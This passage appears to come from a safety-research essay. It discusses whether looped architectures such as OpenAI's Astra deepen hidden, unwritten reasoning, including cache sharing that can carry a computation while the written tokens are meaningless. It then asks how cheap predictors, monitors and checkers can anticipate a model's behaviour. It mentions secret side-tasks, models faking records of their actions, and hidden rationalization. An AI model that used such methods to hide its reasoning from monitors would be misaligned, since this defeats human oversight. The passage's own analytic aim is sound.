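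The value of a loop depends on the model's architecture and training. Sending the training signal back through only the last few loops, which some developers do to save computation, lowered φ to 0.38. Giving the model several parallel residual streams between loops raised φ to 0.65.

These figures measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, but loops may help more with serial problems. Schwethelm and colleagues cite comparisons at equal computation in which looped models did worse at recalling knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. This makes sense because running the same weights again gives a model more steps but no extra parameters for storing facts.

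Looping appears more worthwhile in mixture-of-experts models, where a developer can make the layers narrower to offset the extra computation of the second pass, and add experts to restore the number of parameters. *SMELT* (2026) tested models that run the middle half of their layers twice. In its experiments with 200 million parameters, the best ordinary and looped models both had 12 distinct layers, but the looped model ran six of them twice, for a total of 18. Larger experiments suggested that looping saves about 7% to 18% of training computation. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) fits a law in which the gain from further loops is bounded and depends on the share of experts that are active.

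The savings are much smaller than the 50% to 90% reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). They give developers a reason to loop a model a few times, but not hundreds of times. The larger models built so far fit this pattern.

| Model | Parameters | Repeated layers | Loops in training | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 on average | about 132 |
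| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 20 billion, 2 billion active | not given | 2 | not given |

Huginn can also run 64 loops after training, or about 260 layers per token. Its scores on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops, but its score on a test of plausible story endings levelled off after about eight. Nanbeige's developers tried a third loop and found the gain too small to justify the extra computation.

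### What is known about Astra's architecture

The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused the publication of causing undue alarm. According to Kahn, they said the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. The only public figure for Astra's depth is still Pachocki's "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

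OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, and a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement as well as a looped one. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops, assuming a single pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

Researchers also disagree about whether the architecture caused the jump in hidden reasoning. Pachocki had said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture changes. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but consider the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The hop counts fit their view. If Astra is about twice as deep as Sol and a hop takes the same number of layers in both, two or three hops would become four to six. But the add-on for Qwen3-8B produced a far larger gain with no extra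 layers, so a change in training could have caused Astra's gain too. OpenAI could test this by running Astra with fewer loops, if it has any, and repeating the measurements.

Astra's hidden computation still has limits. OpenAI gave it programming tasks and asked it to secretly solve a mathematics problem at the same time, using problems for which Astra normally writes between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could read everything it wrote always noticed. A half-hour horizon on competition problems therefore does not mean that the model can do without long written reasoning.

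### A depth setting that developers could raise

Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops that OpenAI has set low for now. He asked whether the company could make Astra much deeper with little or no further training, and whether the design makes it natural to add many more loops in later models.

Extra layers in an ordinary model increase the compute needed throughout training, and a developer cannot add them afterwards. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* notes that a developer can instead train a looped model mostly with few loops and raise the number later. It suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough for a model to work out, unseen, a reliable way to fake the record of its own actions, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

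More loops do not always help. A literature summary that Claude Fable wrote for the same post cites small looped models that became unpredictable when run for more loops than in training. Huginn could use 64 loops, but it had occasionally run that many in training. Ouro provides the strongest reason to take Greenblatt's first question seriously. It is far smaller than Astra and needed only a small trained add-on to make good use of twice its original number of loops.

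Many of the experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. It is somewhat reassuring that a few loops currently seem to give the best return on computation, but the studies behind that conclusion measured how well models predict text. A company that cared mainly about hard reasoning problems might find more loops worth the extra computation.

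### Caches shared between loops

Limiting the number of loops per token does not always limit the depth of hidden computation. For each token, a transformer's KV cache stores the data that later tokens will need for attention. A looped model normally keeps separate entries for each loop, so information cannot pass from a later loop to an earlier one. For example, the first loop of a new token can use only what earlier tokens had computed by their first loop.

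A developer can save memory by letting later loops overwrite the cache entries of earlier ones. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but stores entries for only five. Loop 6 overwrites the entry from loop 1, so the first loop on the next token reads what the model computed in the sixth loop on the previous one. The model can carry that result through five more loops and pass it on in the same way. Over 100 tokens, the hidden chain could grow to about 500 loops, even though the model runs only ten on each token. The written tokens could be meaningless, because the result travels through the cache.

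Huginn's developers describe a scheme of this kind and acknowledge that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. Opaque serial depth would reflect the difference because it measures the longest hidden path across the whole text. Pachocki did not say whether his figure refers to one token or a whole reply.

There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way. The usual reply is that a claim about the depth of the computation graph should count such paths, so Pachocki's claim would be seriously misleading if Astra did share its cache. Sharing can also make a model worse. When Nanbeige's developers let both loops use the same cache, this halved the memory needed but lowered the model's performance, and they released the version with separate caches. OpenAI could settle whether Astra does this by publishing how its loops use the cache, along with the greatest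 depth over a full reply.

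## What a cheaper system can anticipate about a model's reading

A developer may want to know how a model will interpret an input before letting the model act on it. One option is to give the same input to a system that uses less computation, such as a smaller language model or a simple classifier, and have it predict the model's interpretation. This gets harder as models learn to do more steps without writing them down, because the predictor has to reach the result of those steps with less computation.

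The predictor has to forecast the model's interpretation even when that interpretation is wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B misstated this range in 26 of 30 replies, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic, so a predictor that worked through the code correctly would have made the wrong forecast.

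Nobody can observe a model's interpretation directly, so researchers test predictors on things that depend on it, such as the model's next word, its answer, or whether that answer is right.

### Depth, knowledge and procedure

A predictor can fall short of the model in depth, in knowledge or in the procedure it has learned.

| Shortfall | What goes wrong | Measurements that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
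| Too little depth | The predictor runs out of serial steps before it reaches the model's interpretation | Reach of both systems on the same task; the task's ceiling |
| Too little knowledge | The predictor doesn't know a fact or a code that the model knows | Accuracy on single steps |
| A different procedure | The predictor has the depth and the knowledge but does something else with the input | Agreement between systems matched for size and single-step accuracy |

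A tester can separate these causes to some extent by first testing the predictor on single steps. If it can't identify element 86 as radon, it will get the Tesla question wrong however many layers it has. If it gets each step right but can only combine them when allowed to write out its working, depth was probably the obstacle, although writing also gives it more computation of other kinds. If its forecasts are still wrong with written working, the predictor and the model probably follow different procedures, as a careful reader of code and Gemma did with randomNum.

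### When the model answers in one pass

If the model interprets the input in a single forward pass, the computation is shallow, and a smaller predictor may have enough layers to match it. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only about 2.4 times as many layers. Models also leave many of their layers unused. Even with its trained add-on, Qwen3-8B passes references along a chain only in layers 14 to 22 of 36, so a predictor with far fewer layers could in principle follow them just as far.

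The predictor may also write down intermediate results when the model doesn't. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters follows 24 references in one pass over a 1,000-token prompt. A predictor with one billion parameters could write down one result per reference, which adds 24 tokens but means it never has to follow more than one reference per pass. The compute needed to run a transformer is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the predictor would use about 1% as much as the model.

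Depth alone therefore doesn't necessarily rule out a smaller predictor, but the theory doesn't imply that one exists. A circuit that reproduces the model's forward pass may have to be as large as the model, particularly if the interpretation depends on facts stored in the model's weights.

### When the model writes first

A model's interpretation is harder to predict in a fixed number of passes if the model writes a long chain of thought before settling on it. A predictor with that limit is itself a shallow circuit, so its forecasts can't match the correct answer more often than the task's ceiling for such circuits allows. The model can be right far more often by using its written working, and the predictor fails whenever the model is right and the forecast names a different answer.

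If the usual conjecture holds, a fixed-depth predictor can get at most 1/60 of long random products in the group A5 right, or about 1.7%. If the model gets 90% of them right, the predictor can name the model's answer at most 11.7% of the time, which is the 1.7% that the predictor can get right plus the 10% that the model gets wrong. By the Depth theorem that He and colleagues proved, the predictor also cannot closely imitate the model's chain.

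This limit applies to the number of passes, not the size of the predictor. A small model that writes a chain as long as the large model's isn't a fixed-depth predictor, so the theorem doesn't rule out its success. A predictor can use less compute for each serial step, but on tasks like A5 it can't reduce the number of steps to a constant.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Many hardness results cover only the worst case, showing that no shallow circuit is right on every input. He et al. point out that a shallow circuit may still succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of such a task's inputs. Results about average inputs are stronger, but they cover special tasks, such as computing random products in particular groups, and hold only for long lists.

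Most ordinary text probably needs few serial steps. Base models that can follow only about two references in a row still handle ordinary prose well, and writing out reasoning hardly raised scores on tests of general knowledge. A long chain of thought isn't good evidence of a long serial computation. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracked how a model's predicted answer changes as it writes, and found that many tokens come after that answer has stopped changing.

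On some problems the written steps clearly matter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their working on 200 school mathematics problems, asked for the answer immediately, and concluded that the models were computing towards it step by step. How well a predictor does therefore depends on the kind of input, and its average accuracy on ordinary text offers little assurance if someone chooses inputs to defeat it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no input filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably catch harmful prompts, though they grant that the model in their proof may be contrived.

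### A bound on agreement

Accuracy scores alone put limits on how often two systems can give the same answer. Let A be the model's accuracy and B the accuracy of the predictor's forecasts when a tester marks them as answers. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so if each question has one correct answer,

A + B − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |A − B|.

The two versions of Qwen3-8B that Jin and colleagues compared on 24-line chains show how restrictive this can be. The adapted version, which has a trained add-on, got 198 of 200 programs right (99%), and the original got 31 right (15.5%). Suppose both answered the same programs and we used the original's answers to forecast the adapted version's. The forecasts would match on at least 29 programs (14.5%) and at most 33 (16.5%). To reach 33, the adapted version would have to get right all 31 programs that the original got right, and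 both would have to give the same wrong answers on the two that the adapted version missed.

The two versions have the same layers and share nearly all their parameters, but they apply different procedures to the program. Equal size and depth therefore do not guarantee that one model can predict another. A lack of knowledge can't explain the failure here, because the chains involve no outside facts.

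Part of the gap comes from the form of the original's answers. The add-ons at layers 14 and 26 both mostly remove that problem, but the layer 14 version scored 96.5% and the layer 26 version 54.5%. By the same formula, those two versions agree on between 51% and 58% of programs, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two nouns.

The bound is useful only when the accuracies differ a lot. If two systems are each right half the time, they may agree always or never. The bound applies to forecasts of the model's answer, and forecasting whether the model will be right can be much easier than forecasting its answer. A predictor that always predicted success would be correct about the adapted Qwen3-8B 99% of the time without following a single reference.

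### Guessing the next token

Companies already widely use low-compute predictors to speed up language models. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and a large target model checks them all in one pass. The target keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then adds its own next token.

If the target gives a token x the probability p(x) and the draft gives it q(x), the target accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). Averaged over the draft's guesses, the acceptance rate is

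α = Σ min(p(x), q(x)),

which measures how far the two sets of probabilities overlap. If the target gives three possible words 70%, 20% and 10%, and the draft gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, then α is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 80%.

*Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the target on all 500 problems of MATH-500. The draft models proposed five tokens at a time. On average, the target accepted 3.94 of every five tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter draft in its own family, but only 2.67 from a draft of the same size in another family. These averages correspond to acceptance rates of about 92% and 80% per token. Since the two drafts are the same size, the difference must come from what they had learned.

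The rejections clustered on words such as "wait" and "however", which a reasoning model uses to change direction. The expected acceptance rate at these words was 79% for the draft model from the same family and 44% for the other, whereas both did well on numbers and operators. Meng then trained the related draft model further on about 10,000 correct chains of thought, but the number of accepted tokens did not rise, even when the training put extra weight on the uncertain positions. So a small model can predict most of a larger model's text and still be poor at predicting when the larger model will change direction.

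Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026), in *LK Losses*, trained much smaller drafts, typically with 1% to 5% of the target's parameters. The table gives the average number of tokens produced per pass of the target with their best training method. The drafts guessed seven tokens at a time, and the target always chose its most likely token. The counts include the token that the target adds itself.

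| Target | Parameters | Conversation | Programming | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 3.84 | 4.89 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 4.00 | 5.21 | 5.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 2.86 | 2.51 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 3.36 | 4.74 | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 4.00 | 4.77 | 5.72 |

Larger targets were not consistently harder to predict. The draft model was a single transformer layer for every target except DeepSeek-V3, and the targets had up to 94 layers. However, these drafts also take the target's internal activations as input, so they can use the deep processing the target has already done on the text so far. Their success is therefore weak evidence about how well a predictor without those activations would do.

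The kind of text also matters, and its effect seems to depend on the draft model. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) paired a 1.1-billion-parameter draft with the older Llama 2 7B. The target accepted 54% of the guesses overall, 56.5% in chat and 51.8% in mathematics, and the chance of three acceptances in a row was 14% to 18%. *Exstill* (2026), which tested drafts for five targets, reports the opposite order, with each pass yielding 4.3 to 5.2 tokens on school mathematics but 2.9 to 3.9 on open-ended conversation. Abdellatif suggests that the old draft could not match the larger model's arithmetic but shared its stock phrases. A draft that can do the arithmetic would guess more accurately in mathematics, because a calculation leaves less choice about what comes next.

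All these figures measure how well the draft predicts the next few tokens, given everything the target has already written. The draft never has to predict far ahead, which may be why Meng found no fall in acceptance over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Forecasting from the prompt alone is harder. At 92% acceptance per token, and if acceptances were independent, the draft would get through 100 tokens without a rejection only about once in 4,000 attempts. This calculation overstates the difficulty of forecasting the final answer, since many different chains of reasoning can lead to it.

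### Forecasting success and changes in behaviour

A predictor that sees only the question can try to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to do this for Llama3-70B's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Llama3-70B's predictions were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's were right 78.2% of the time.

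The researchers take this as evidence that a model has no special knowledge of its own success. But always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model, because Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model can rank questions well by difficulty and still seldom be confident enough to predict a failure.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to forecast a model's success from activations at the end of the question, taken either from the model itself or from another model of similar size. They scored the forecasts with a measure that depends only on their ranking. On the full test sets, the other models' activations generally worked about as well as the model's own. One reason is that the models' successes and failures match on about 80% of the factual questions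 and 75% of the mathematical ones.

The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This is direct evidence for a shortfall of knowledge. Whether a model remembers a given fact depends on the model, and an outsider can't fully tell from the question, whereas any competent reader can see how hard a mathematics problem is.

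Karvonen and colleagues tested forecasts that are closer to predicting how a model interprets its prompt. Their predictor takes a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, such as renaming max and min, and predicts whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. They determined the correct answer by running the edited prompt many times. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points.

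Training on such cases made Qwen3-8B much better at predicting its own behaviour. On new cases it did nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model that had no such training. Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B equally well after training on the same cases, and the reverse was also true. A small model can therefore learn to predict another model's behaviour from examples. The test leaves out edits with a moderate effect and behaviour that changes for no clear reason, so predictions about arbitrary edits would probably be worse.

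### Whether a model predicts itself best

If a model had private knowledge of how it reads an input, the best way to predict its behaviour might be to ask it a short question about what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on 12 models with nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured, for each school subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The table shows how well different forecasts correlated with the models' actual behaviour, where 1 would be perfect.

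| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The other models' forecasts about themselves | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better forecasts than asking it about AI in general, and frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones. The best forecast used no information about the model. It works because models have much in common, so it fails where they differ greatly. On one such evaluation, which tested whether agents break a policy, the correlation was −0.09.

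A different experiment suggests that models have some self-knowledge. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case, after seeing its first decision with or without the explanation. The explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which removed between 11% and 37% of their errors. Explanations from a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger.

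The two results are compatible because Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of a decision the model had just made, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts of how often a model would do something. The explanations are also unreliable, leading all five predictors to the wrong forecast in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

Researchers also disagree about what an advantage in self-prediction would mean. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some attribute it to privileged access, meaning information that only the model has about itself. Others point out that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. The distinction matters little for building a low-compute predictor. A related model should do better than an unrelated one, as Meng's drafts did, and a record of the target's past behaviour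 can make up much of the difference.

### Anticipating, watching and checking

A developer can also start the model and read its activations, read its written reasoning, or wait for the answer and check it, instead of predicting its interpretation from outside. The table compares the compute these methods use as a percentage of a full run of the model, again estimating compute as parameters times tokens. It assumes a model with 100 billion parameters, a predictor or checker with one billion, a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

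| Method | Cost up to the verdict | Extra cost if the model runs anyway | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, one pass | 0.1% | 0.1% | Long serial work, facts and habits particular to the model |
| Predictor with equally long working | 1% | 1% | Facts and habits particular to the model |
| Reading activations after the prompt | 9% | Almost nothing | Whatever the model works out only by writing |
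| Reading the written working | 101% | 1% | Steps and motives that the text leaves out |
| Checking the answer alone | 100% | 0.1% | How the model got there; errors that are hard to spot |

Anticipating a model's reading takes by far the least computation of any way to reach a verdict, but it saves computation only if the forecast can be used to prevent or redirect the run. If the model will run anyway, reading its activations adds less computation than making a forecast.

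A model's activations before it writes its first word can be quite informative about what it will do. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that they predict failures on competition mathematics better than human difficulty ratings do. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), classifiers predicted gpt-oss-20b's final decisions about using tools before it began to reason, though the predictions got worse for a while early in the reasoning. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, could predict after only a few tokens of reasoning whether a model would answer correctly, but less reliably on harder questions.

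These forecasts concern success or a choice among a few actions. Activations at the end of the prompt come from a single pass, so a classifier that reads them has the same limits as any other shallow circuit and can't work out a long product in A5. Reading them also requires access to the model's internals, and tools that put activations into words are still limited. Karvonen and colleagues gave their Opus predictor three such tools, and none made its forecasts better than those based on the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never detected that one caused the other. If the input is in cipher, the activations might contain the decoded words, although the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B found only weak signs of this.

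By the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can recover the answer from a model's written working as often as the model gets it right. A small monitor can also process the whole text in parallel, but it misses whatever the model did without writing. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that follow a hint in the prompt and then justify the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. A reader of the text would see an ordinary argument, but classifiers could detect the hint's influence from activations before the model had written anything.

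A system can check a finished answer instead of forecasting it, but a checker that takes little compute isn't necessarily accurate. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models to judge whether an answer is correct. It judged Gemma3-27B's MMLU answers correctly 83.6% of the time. Gemma is right on 78.8% of these questions, so the checker was less than five points more accurate than approving every answer. A checker trained only on Gemma's record scored 79.6%.

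How hard an answer is to check depends on what the model outputs. If it outputs the whole decoded text of a cipher, a checker can encode that text again and compare the letters with the ciphertext. This takes only a few serial steps even for the autokey cipher with arbitrary tables, because every plain letter is known and each comparison needs only two of them. If the model outputs only the last letter, the checker has to do the full decoding. Likewise, a product in A5 given without its working is as hard to check as to compute.

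Checking also happens only after the model has produced its output. That is harmless when the output is a paragraph that a person will read first, but an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message because of a misreading. In those cases, even a mediocre forecast can be worth the small amount of compute it takes.
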